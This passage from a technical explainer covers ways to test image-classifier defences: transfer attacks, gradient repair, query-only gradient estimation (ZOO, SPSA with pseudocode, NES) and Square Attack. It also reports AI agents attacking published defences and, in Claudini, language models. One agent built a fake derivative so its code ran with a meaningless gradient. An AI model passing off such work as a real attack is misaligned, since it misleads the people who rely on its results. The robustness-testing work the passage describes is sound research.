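A tester can also build a copy of the defence without the part that masks the gradient, run PGD on the copy, and try the resulting images on the real model. This *transfer attack* works when the two models make similar mistakes. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that perturbations made for an undefended model often fool one trained on single-step adversarial examples. Transfer also exposed the weakness of the thermometer encoding before anyone repaired its gradient. The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but images made for an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced its accuracy to 67%.

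A better copy keeps the weights and every component that differentiates cleanly, and changes only the part that masks the gradient. Images made for a completely undefended network failed to expose most of the weaknesses of PixelDefend and the competition-winning denoiser. The tester can also start an attack on the real defence from the transferred image, so that the search begins beyond some of the obstacles.

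Someone who can access only a model's outputs has to build the copy from other models, which is less dependable. *TransferBench*, a 2025 comparison of such attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, found that existing methods did not generalise to the harder settings, and that refining the images with queries to the target helped little or not at all. A failed transfer attack from an unrelated model is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

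### What repair achieved on nine defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof of it. The table shows how the attacks fared against the seven with obfuscated gradients and against the other two.

| Defence | Images | Obfuscated gradient | How the attack got round it | Accuracy left |
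|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Yes | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Yes | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Yes | High-confidence examples from the plain classifier | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Yes | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Yes | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Yes | BPDA | 9% |
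| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | Yes | BPDA | 55% |
| Training on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | No | Ordinary gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | No | Ordinary gradient attack | 15% |

The budgets and image sets differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the defences. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a detector that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours, and its designers said they had not meant it as a defence. Cascade adversarial training adds examples made for one model to the training set of a second. Where designers combined a defence with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone. The combinations did no better than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from the reported 80% to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone, and adding PixelDefend to adversarial training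 brought no improvement.

None of the seven defences needed a query-only attack. That is encouraging for gradient repair, but in each case the paper described the mechanism, the code was short enough to study, and the attackers were specialists. The result for Defense-GAN is less encouraging. This defence replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs, so a perfect version of the defence would have no robustness. In practice, the search for the nearest image is imperfect, which spoils those examples, and their BPDA attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Some of the failures may be due to obscurity rather than robustness, so a tester in this position has good reason to add a query-only attack.

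### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

A more recent defence combined several causes of masking and passed the standard test suite. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier meant to respond to images more as people do. It makes four versions of each CIFAR image, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then resizes them to the same size and stacks them. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network classifies the stack at once.

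The model also reads a prediction from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the last layer see a dog as a car, most earlier layers still see a dog. They combine the layers' predictions by a rule called CrossMax. If $Z_{n,c}$ is the logit that predictor $n$ gives to class $c$, the rule computes

$$A_{n,c} = Z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} Z_{n,c'}, \qquad B_{n,c} = A_{n,c} - \max_{n'} A_{n',c},$$

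and the final score of class $c$ is the third-highest value of $B_{n,c}$ over the layers. When the predictors are separate models of equal quality, the rule takes the median. The subtractions stop one overconfident predictor, or one class, from dominating the result. Taking a middle value means that the predictor which sets a class's score keeps changing as the attacker pushes on it, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted this "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker".

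It also gives a poor gradient. Suppose three predictors choose between dog and car, and all three score dog higher, by 3, 1 and 5 points. The first subtraction gives every predictor a score of 0 for dog, and scores of −3, −1 and −5 for car. The second subtracts the best car score, −1, from each car score, which leaves −2, 0 and −4. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car. The car median is the first predictor's value minus the second's, so a gradient step that raises it pushes the first predictor towards car and the second *away* from car, and takes no account of the third. But the final label changes to car only when two of the three predictors score car higher, and the second predictor, which the gradient pushes the wrong way, is the easiest to switch.

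The random noise, shifts and colour changes then make each of these gradients differ from the last, which causes most of the spikes in Zhang and colleagues' plots.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy (92 of 128 test images) on CIFAR-10 for their best model without adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. For this final figure they used AutoAttack's setting for random models, which runs two versions of APGD and leaves out Square Attack, the query-only component. During development they had run all four of the usual attacks and found that the two strongest gradient attacks caused most of the loss in accuracy. Square Attack therefore added little in development and could not correct the final figure.

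They also proposed that a model with interpretable attacks will be robust. When they optimised an image against the model and allowed large changes, the changes looked meaningful to a person, such as a pear turning into two apples, where an ordinary network yields noise. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, calls this evidence perhaps even more convincing than the attack results. But a gradient that points towards a recognisable apple when large changes are allowed can still be a bad guide to the small changes that a robustness test allows.

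Zhang and colleagues then built an adaptive attack (one designed for this particular defence) in stages. The figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. They come from the corrected version of the paper, because a bug in the first version let perturbations exceed the budget.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Further drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | |
| PGD | 54.0 | 7.8 |
| With transfer added | 32.6 | 21.4 |
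| With EOT added | 27.5 | 5.1 |
| With further tuning | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Better of two attacks on each image | 10.9 | 0.4 |

Plain PGD did better than the whole AutoAttack suite, possibly because APGD shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, and on a noisy model the loss can seem to stop rising by chance. Transfer brought the largest single drop. EOT brought a drop of only 5.1 points despite the defence's heavy randomness, but it might have brought a larger one if the attackers had added it first, since the size of each drop depends on the order of the stages. Tuning contributed over 16 points, so applying BPDA or EOT once with default settings can make a defence look stronger than it is.

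In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) replied to the first version, pointing out the bug and objecting that the attack had targeted a weak demonstration model. He ran his own adaptive attack, within the budget, on a stronger model that used all 54 layers of a large network. He reported a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where the original paper had claimed 46% to 48% under AutoAttack. The defence may therefore keep some robustness, but its own designer's adaptive attack also found many adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed.

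Fort also objects to what counts as an error. He showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. If a change within 8/255 alters what a person sees, the assumption behind the perturbation budget fails and the model has arguably made no mistake. But two small, blurry images and a restricted list of answers can't establish how often this happens, and it would have to happen very often to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

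### The tester's labour against the machine's

Repairing a gradient may save computing time, but it takes a specialist's time, and attempts to automate the work give some idea of where that time goes. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break 51 implementations of published defences. Each agent received the code, a working way to run the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and succeeded if the altered images it returned cut the model's accuracy to less than half its original level. Building the benchmark was also laborious, because only 46 of 211 suitably varied papers with public code had code that ran after a few hours of effort on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software and missing instructions.

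The agents followed the same stages as a human attacker. They rewrote the defence as a function from image to class probabilities, made it differentiable, used FGSM to check whether the gradient was useful, and then extended the attack to PGD. The best agent in the March 2025 version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most of its failures after the first stage came from operations with no straightforward derivative or from gradients that did not help the attack. In one case, an agent wrapped the difficult operation in a custom function whose derivative was that of the sum of the input pixels. The code ran and produced a nonzero gradient, but that gradient was unrelated to the defence. A human tester in a hurry can make the same mistake with BPDA, so the FGSM check is worth running,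 and it takes only a minute.

On 20 defences, the agent had a working model but could not build a successful gradient attack. It could have started a query-only attack on each without solving the problems that stopped it. Carlini and colleagues list this as a weakness of their benchmark, since gradient-free search can break many defences without the skill they wanted to measure. They add that white-box attacks often do better.

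It is sensible to try a query-only attack first, because it can run overnight while someone reads the code. If it breaks the model, the robustness claim is refuted, and the repair is needed only if the exact robust accuracy matters. If accuracy stays high, the tester still has to attempt the repair, because "Ensemble everything everywhere" also kept high accuracy under that kind of attack.

Automation is making the labour cheaper. The agents in Carlini and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. On one graphics card, they took 24 to 56 hours to attack all 51 defences and 24 simplified classroom versions, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes each. In the final version, published that July, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the classroom ones. The strongest single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. The gap between real and classroom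 defences suggests that much of the difficulty comes from untidy research code.

Those agents are now more than a year old. *Claudini* (2026) gave newer agents over 30 published attacks on language models, a fixed computing budget and a program that scored each attempt. The agents devised algorithms that beat all of the published ones. *Claudini* argues that new defences should, at minimum, survive attacks of this kind. This is reasonable where a tester has the resources, though survival shows only that one more search failed to break the defence.

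The attacks in *Claudini* had full access to the models, but gradients are less informative for text than for images. A pixel value can change by a tiny amount, but a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit, can only be replaced by another token. The gradient at a token is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of replacing it.

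## Estimating a gradient from output scores

PGD needs a direction for each step, and a tester can estimate one without differentiating the model. The tester can move a pixel slightly above and then slightly below its original value, and compare the two losses. A zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient from many such comparisons and otherwise works much like PGD. It normally needs scores or loss values, because such small changes to the input rarely alter the label.

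### Central differences and the size of the step

Write $f(x)$ for the loss at input $x$, and $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 at pixel value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Let $f_i'$, $f_i''$ and $f_i'''$ be the first three derivatives of the loss with respect to that pixel value. If the loss is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(x \pm \delta e_i) = f(x) \pm \delta f_i' + \frac{\delta^2}{2} f_i'' \pm \frac{\delta^3}{6} f_i''' + \dots$$

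Subtracting the minus version from the plus version cancels $f(x)$ and the curvature term $f_i''$. Dividing by $2\delta$ then leaves the *central difference*:

$$\frac{f(x + \delta e_i) - f(x - \delta e_i)}{2\delta} = f_i' + \frac{\delta^2}{6} f_i''' + \dots$$

The distance $\delta$ is the *difference step*. A one-sided difference compares $f(x + \delta e_i)$ with $f(x)$. Its error is about $\delta f_i''/2$, which shrinks more slowly than the central difference's error as $\delta$ falls. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$, the derivative is 3. With a step of 0.1, the one-sided difference is 3.31 and the central difference is 3.01.

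A smaller step gives a more accurate estimate on a smooth function, until rounding interferes, but on a masked model it can reproduce the masking. For example, $f(x) = \lfloor 10x \rfloor / 10$ rounds down to the nearest tenth, so its derivative at $x = 0.55$ is 0. A central difference with a step of 0.01 also gives 0, because $f(0.56)$ and $f(0.54)$ are both 0.5. With a step of 0.1, it compares $f(0.65) = 0.6$ with $f(0.45) = 0.4$ and gives $0.2/0.2 = 1$, which is the overall slope of the staircase.

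An attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.031 could not exploit that slope at this pixel, since every value from 0.519 to 0.581 rounds down to 0.5. Queries may exceed the budget because only the final image has to respect it, but with a wide step the attacker can measure a slope that no permitted change can exploit. The slope becomes useful when an image has thousands of pixel values. If those values are spread evenly between thresholds 0.1 apart, about 31% of them are within 0.031 of the next threshold in whichever direction the attack pushes them.

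### One pixel value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on the central difference, with a step of 0.0001. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimization. Each iteration picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and updates only those values. The attack minimises the squared size of the change plus a multiple of

$$\max\Big\{\log p_y - \max_{i \neq y} \log p_i,\; 0\Big\},$$

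where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The logarithms stop one very confident class from swamping the others. They also undo the exponentials that turn logits into probabilities, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. ZOO can therefore recover the logit margin from a model that returns only probabilities, provided none of them has rounded to zero. On the ballot classifier whose wrong-class probability did round to zero, the logarithm would be minus infinity.

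ZOO fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image. Its changes averaged 0.200 in Euclidean distance, only slightly larger than the 0.180 of the Carlini–Wagner gradient attack. ZOO took 3.43 minutes per image, compared with 0.20 minutes for the gradient attack.

Chen and colleagues also found that an attack can itself mask gradients. They kept pixel values valid by writing each one as $(1 + \tanh w)/2$ and searching over $w$. The tanh function is nearly flat where the pixel is close to black or white, so on handwritten digits the score differences vanished in limited-precision arithmetic. They went back to clipping the pixels directly.

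Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per input value, so a 299 by 299 colour image, which has 268,203 values, needs 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues reduced this by searching for a 32 by 32 pattern of changes and enlarging it to cover the image, which succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet pictures. This search found no adversarial example for a picture of a bagel. They then managed the harder task of making the model call the bagel a grand piano, by starting with a 32 by 32 pattern and refining it to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128. A failed search over coarse patterns is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

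### One block at a time

The tester can also change a whole block of pixel values together. If $B$ is the block and $e_B$ has a 1 for each of its members, the central difference along $e_B$ estimates the sum of their derivatives:

$$\frac{f(x + \delta e_B) - f(x - \delta e_B)}{2\delta} \approx \sum_{i \in B} f_i'.$$

The attack then moves every value in the block the same way. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, one colour at a time, divide a CIFAR image into 192 blocks, so an estimate takes 384 queries, two per block. Bhagoji, He and colleagues used grouping in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* so that the number of queries would not depend on the size of the image. Their groups could be random. They also tried differences along principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most, as *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks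 on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes.

Grouping pixels loses information when derivatives within a group have opposite signs and cancel. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) found in *Prior Convictions* that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, so square blocks lose less information than random groups do.

### All pixels at once: SPSA

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every pixel value in every query. It draws a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and compares the losses at $x + \delta v$ and $x - \delta v$. For a small step on a smooth loss, the difference divided by $2\delta$ is close to $\sum_j v_j f_j'$, a single number that mixes the derivatives of all the pixels. Multiplying it by $v_i$ gives the estimate for pixel value $i$:

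$$v_i \sum_j v_j f_j' = f_i' + \sum_{j \neq i} v_i v_j f_j'.$$

The product $v_i v_j$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the unwanted terms average to zero over many draws. Suppose an image has two pixel values with derivatives 3 and 1. The draw $(+1, +1)$ gives a sum of 4 and an estimate of $(4, 4)$. The draw $(+1, -1)$ gives a sum of 2 and an estimate of $(2, -2)$. The two estimates average to $(3, 1)$, the true gradient.

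Uesato and colleagues turned SPSA into an attack that minimises the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The margin is negative when the model is wrong. A simple version looks like this:

```
inputs:  margin(z)   runs the complete defended model on z
         x0          original image
         eps         perturbation budget
         delta       difference step
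         alpha       size of each update
         n           directions per estimate
         T           maximum number of iterations

x = x0 + random change within eps, clipped to valid pixel values
repeat T times:
    g = 0
    for i = 1 to n:
        v = random vector of +1s and -1s, one entry per pixel value
        d = (margin(x + delta*v) - margin(x - delta*v)) / (2*delta)
        g = g + d*v/n
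    x = x - alpha*g
    clip x to within eps of x0 and to valid pixel values
    if margin(x) < 0: return x
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Uesato and colleagues replaced the plain update with Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. They also kept the attack running until the margin was below −5, so that the model got the final image clearly wrong.

### Natural evolution strategies and the smoothing argument

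Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reached a very similar algorithm by a different argument, and theirs explains why a finite step helps against masking. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), which maximise the average loss in a cloud of points around the image instead of the loss at the image itself. Let $u$ be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and let $\sigma$ set the width of the cloud. The smoothed loss is

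$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x + \sigma u)\big] = \int f(z)\, p_\sigma(z - x)\, dz,$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density. In the integral, $x$ appears only in the density, so taking the gradient does not require a derivative of $f$. The gradient of $p_\sigma(z - x)$ with respect to $x$ is $p_\sigma(z - x)(z - x)/\sigma^2$. Substituting $z = x + \sigma u$ gives

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x + \sigma u)\, u\big] = \frac{1}{2\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[\big(f(x + \sigma u) - f(x - \sigma u)\big)\, u\big].$$

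The last step holds because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely. Replacing the expectation with an average over random draws gives the NES estimate, which differs from SPSA only in using Gaussian numbers instead of random signs. The smoothed loss has a gradient even if the original loss is flat, jagged or discontinuous, as long as the original loss is bounded.

For the staircase function at 0.55, the nearest thresholds are 0.05 away on each side. The smoothed derivative and the share of random draws that reach a threshold are as follows.

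| Width $\sigma$ | Draws that reach a threshold | Smoothed derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00006% | 0.00003 |
| 0.02 | 1.2% | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 32% | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 62% | 1.00 |

SPSA smooths the loss slightly differently. Its expected gradient estimate for one pixel value is the central difference for that value, averaged over random shifts of $\pm\delta$ in all the others. These shifts help when a defence rounds combinations of pixels, as JPEG compression does. Changing one pixel alone may not alter the rounded result, but shifting the others sometimes brings the combination close enough to a rounding threshold that changing that pixel does alter it.

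Gradient estimation can work on models that cannot be differentiated, because with a finite step it estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. Uesato and colleagues used such an estimate to break JPEG compression. *SoK* (2023), a review of query-only attacks, calls gradient estimation "illogical" for these models. That is true when the step is vanishingly small, because the derivative is zero or doesn't exist. The objection applies better to ZOO than to Uesato's attack, because ZOO's step of 0.0001 would rarely cross a threshold in, say, an ensemble of boosted decision trees.

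Smoothing cannot help if the loss is the same at every sampled point, as when the cross-entropy rounds to zero at all of them. It can also mislead, because the smoothed loss may rise in a direction where the real loss within the perturbation budget does not.

### Choosing the difference step

A large step biases the estimate, since it measures a trend over a distance instead of the slope at a point. A small step makes it unstable, since it divides by a small number and so magnifies any error in the outputs. Suppose each output can be wrong by up to $\tau$, and the third derivative is at most $M$. The error of a central difference is then at most about

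$$\frac{M\delta^2}{6} + \frac{\tau}{\delta},$$

which is smallest at $\delta = (3\tau/M)^{1/3}$. Take $M = 1$ for illustration. If $\tau$ is $10^{-7}$, roughly the rounding error of 32-bit numbers near 1, the best step is about 0.007. If a service rounds its scores to three decimal places, $\tau$ is 0.0005 and the best step is about 0.11. Noisy outputs call for a larger step for the same reason, which a defence can exploit by adding noise on purpose, as in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019).

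In *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, Hayes (2018) tested step sizes of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 on 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, with a budget of 0.05. The attack had to make the model choose the class it had originally ranked least likely. SPSA, NES and a version with uniform random numbers succeeded on every image at every step size when they used two-sided differences. One-sided SPSA succeeded on 99.89% of images at the smallest step size but only 9.88% at the largest.

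Curvature probably causes the difference. In a one-sided estimate, the curvature of the loss adds a term of roughly the same size for every random direction. Each term multiplies its own random vector, so together they add noise that grows with the step size. In a two-sided estimate, these terms cancel exactly. The one-sided version needs fewer queries when it works, with a median of 10,244 at the smallest step size against 19,916 for two-sided SPSA, but its dependence on the step size makes it a poor default for a robustness test.

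Hayes does not report results for masked models, where the step probably matters more, even with two-sided differences. In the staircase example with $\sigma = 0.02$, about 99% of draws give an estimate of exactly 0, and the few that cross a threshold give about 14 on average. The mean estimate is close to 0.18, but an attack that takes only a few dozen draws may well get only zeros. A tester should therefore record how many of the differences are exactly zero. If most are, the tester can enlarge the step, or switch from probabilities to logits in case rounding is the cause. Running the attack at several steps a factor of ten apart takes more queries, but it guards against reporting robustness that comes from one bad setting.

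### What one estimate costs

A CIFAR image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ pixel values, so estimating the gradient with a central difference for each value takes 6,144 queries per step of PGD. White-box PGD computes the same gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

Random directions allow the tester to buy a cheaper and worse estimate. Suppose the tester measures the slope along $n$ random directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and adds up the results. For a smooth loss and a small step, the estimate is the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in those directions. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is then

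$$\cos^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{w_i \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)^2.$$

If the tester used all 3,072 directions, the squares would add up to 1, because the estimate would be the gradient itself. The directions are chosen at random, so each contributes $1/3{,}072$ on average, and $n$ directions contribute $n/3{,}072$. With 100 directions, which take 200 queries, the expected squared cosine is 0.033 and the cosine is about 0.18.

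SPSA and NES draw their directions independently, so the directions overlap slightly. A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng et al., 2019) implies that the corresponding squared figure for SPSA is $n/(3{,}071 + n)$. The overlap barely matters when $n$ is small but makes the estimate substantially less accurate when $n$ is large.

| Directions | Queries | Cosine, directions at right angles | Cosine, independent directions |
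|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | – | 0.85 |

The last row is the setting that Uesato and colleagues used. On a smooth CIFAR model, it takes more than twice as many queries as a full set of one-pixel differences and gives a less accurate gradient. They used that many queries to make the attack reliable, and on a jagged model the one-pixel differences might all be zero.

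### Why a weak estimate can still make progress

A cosine of 0.18 puts the estimate about 80 degrees from the true gradient. Any direction less than 90 degrees from the gradient increases a smooth loss if the step is short enough. For short steps of fixed Euclidean length, the increase is proportional to the cosine, so a step along the estimate increases the loss about 18% as much as a step along the true gradient would. The proportion is roughly the same for PGD's sign steps if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve.

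In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how much of the gradient FGSM needs by setting a randomly chosen 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random. The effects of the random signs cancel on average, so the loss should rise by about 20% as much as with the full gradient, close to the 18% above. One step with a budget of 0.05 still fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images, so the ordinary attack was far stronger than it needed to be. An attack on a robust model has less strength to spare, so a weak gradient estimate is more likely to fail there.

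Repeated steps also help because each estimate uses fresh random directions, so the errors tend to cancel while the small correct components add up. This works only if the gradient changes slowly, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine of about 0.9. If the gradient stayed exactly the same for ten steps, ten estimates of 100 directions each would together be as accurate as one estimate of 1,000, with a cosine of about 0.5 to the true gradient. On a loss surface full of spikes, the gradient at one step is a poor guide to the gradient at the next, so the method depends on the *smoothed* gradient being stable. This is another reason to prefer a larger difference step on a masked model.

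Ilyas and colleagues also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Attackers usually have some prior information, so the researchers reused the previous step's estimate and treated neighbouring pixels alike. This reduced the failure rate on ImageNet from 22.2% to 4.6%, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

Cheng and colleagues instead biased the random directions towards the gradient of a substitute model. By their formula, an attacker who would otherwise sample 100 directions on a CIFAR image should use the substitute's gradient without any queries if its cosine similarity with the true gradient is above about 0.25. The method is efficient, but the formula assumes a differentiable model whose gradient is not zero. The method also makes the attack depend partly on transfer, so a tester who wants evidence independent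 of an earlier transfer attack should run plain SPSA or NES too.

### Uesato and colleagues' test of five defences

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested whether they could predict which defences hide their adversarial examples. For each of five defences, they asked whether the original evaluation would have found any adversarial examples that existed. They expected that it would not have for four of them. The exception was adversarial training, where PGD could follow the gradient through an ordinary network.

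They used 1,000 random test images for each defence except PixelDefend, where they used only 100 because purifying every query took so much computation. SPSA ran for up to 100 iterations with a difference step of 0.01. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | Under the original kind of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy left |
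|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75 | SPSA | below 10 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15 | SPSA | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36 | Gradient averaged over random draws | below 1 |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75 | PGD through the whole model | 0 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47 | SPSA | 51 |

SPSA broke only PixelDefend and JPEG compression. The guided denoiser's result shows the weakness of a transfer attack and is not evidence about gradient estimation. The PixelDefend figure comes from 100 images, so chance alone could move it by several points, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a longer attack might find more adversarial examples.

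The adversarially trained network serves as a control. If SPSA had exceeded the budget because of a bug, or were a much stronger attack than PGD on every model, it should have reduced this network's accuracy well below 47% too. Instead, accuracy under SPSA was 51%, and the attack succeeded on almost no images where PGD had failed. The large drop on PixelDefend is therefore more likely due to that defence's useless gradients than to a general advantage of SPSA.

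This kind of control also requires evidence that the attack can succeed, because an attack that never works would leave the adversarially trained network untouched too. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on undefended networks, where it reduced accuracy to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 51% still overstates the adversarially trained network's robustness, because on about 4% of all the images, PGD succeeded where SPSA had failed.

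The estimators were also compared on the undefended ImageNet network, which had 75% accuracy without an attack. Each attack ran for up to 300 iterations on 100 images, with a different number of difference estimates per iteration.

| Estimates per iteration | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29 | 30 | 72 |
| 512 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

SPSA and NES are practically the same, as their similar formulas suggest. ZOO did much worse, partly because Uesato and colleagues left out the enlarged patterns and other shortcuts that Chen and colleagues had used on large images. With 256 estimates per iteration, ZOO makes at most 76,800 one-pixel updates. A 224 by 224 colour image, the usual input for this network, has 150,528 values, so at least 73,728 of them, nearly half, would stay unchanged.

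### What later tests found

Later results support using SPSA as a check for masking but show that it can miss a great deal. In Gomes's tests, SPSA was again weaker than PGD on the control, the network trained on PGD examples. But SPSA also missed many adversarial examples on the network trained with clipped gradients. On Feature Scatter, it agreed closely with PGD, although AutoAttack showed that both were far too weak.

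Sampling too few directions may explain part of this, since the number of estimates accounted for the difference between 29% and 0% in the comparison above. But even with more queries, SPSA would still move uphill from its starting point, as PGD does, so it can stop at the same poor local maximum if that maximum is wide enough to remain after smoothing.

*SoK* reports that gradient estimation tends to do better when the aim is to make the smallest possible change to the input, and that searches that don't estimate a gradient tend to do better when the change must stay within a fixed limit, especially a limit on the largest change to any pixel. Most robustness tests use that kind of limit.

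## Searching with scores but without a gradient estimate

An attack can use a model's scores without estimating a gradient from them. *Random search*, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963, makes a random change to the current candidate, runs the model on the result, and keeps the change if the loss improves. Otherwise it discards the change. Each new attempt starts from the best candidate so far, so small improvements add up.

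Random search depends only on which of two candidates has the better loss. Multiplying every logit by a constant, which was enough to defeat PGD on the Atzmon model, changes the size of the difference between the losses but not its sign, so the search continues as before unless rounding makes the two losses equal. Random search also wastes fewer queries than SPSA, which uses most of them to measure slopes. Each random search query tests a candidate within the perturbation budget, which may itself be an adversarial example.

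Most random changes to an image do little to advance the attack. A random direction on a CIFAR image typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the gradient, so the method's success depends heavily on what kind of change it proposes.

### Square Attack, step by step

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the score-based attack in AutoAttack, tries coloured squares as perturbations. It minimises the same logit margin as Uesato and colleagues' SPSA attack. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, it works as follows.

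1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe adds either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each colour channel, chosen at random.
2. Look up the current size of the square. If it should cover a fraction $p$ of an image $w$ pixels wide, its side is $\sqrt{p w^2}$, rounded to a whole number.
3. Place the square at a random position, with all positions equally likely.
4. For each colour channel, draw either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ and add it to every pixel in the square. Clip the result to the budget and to valid pixel values.
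5. Run the model. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

The $2\epsilon$ in step 4 is the distance from one edge of a pixel value's permitted range to the other. Suppose the budget is 0.03, the original value is 0.40 and the current value is 0.43. Drawing −0.06 moves the value to 0.37, while drawing +0.06 moves it to 0.49, which is then clipped back to 0.43. Every value therefore stays at an edge of its range, where successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbations usually lie, unless that edge would be below 0 (black) or above 1 (white).

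With a limit of 10,000 queries, $p$ halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. The formula gives these side lengths, in pixels, for the starting values Andriushchenko and colleagues chose.

| Queries so far | ImageNet, 224 pixels wide, $p$ starts at 0.05 | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide, $p$ starts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 50 | 18 |
| 10–50 | 35 | 12 |
| 50–200 | 25 | 9 |
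| 200–1,000 | 18 | 6 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 13 | 4 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 9 | 3 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 6 | 2 |
| 6,000–8,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 8,000–10,000 | 3 | 1 |

The large squares find a rough pattern and the small ones refine it. The schedule of square sizes scales with the query limit, so a 10,000-query run stopped halfway differs from a 5,000-query run, which would already have reached its smallest squares.

When the budget limits Euclidean distance, the attack needs a different update, because all the pixels share the budget and a larger change in one place leaves less for the others. This version of the attack picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

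### Why squares suit image models

The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. A perturbation can change that sum most when it covers every pixel under the filter. If the filter is 3 by 3 and the attack may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square fully covers 16 filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle covers 10. A strip 2 pixels wide covers none, and scattered pixels cover none unless some of them fill a 3 by 3 block. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a shape as close to a square as possible always covers the most positions.

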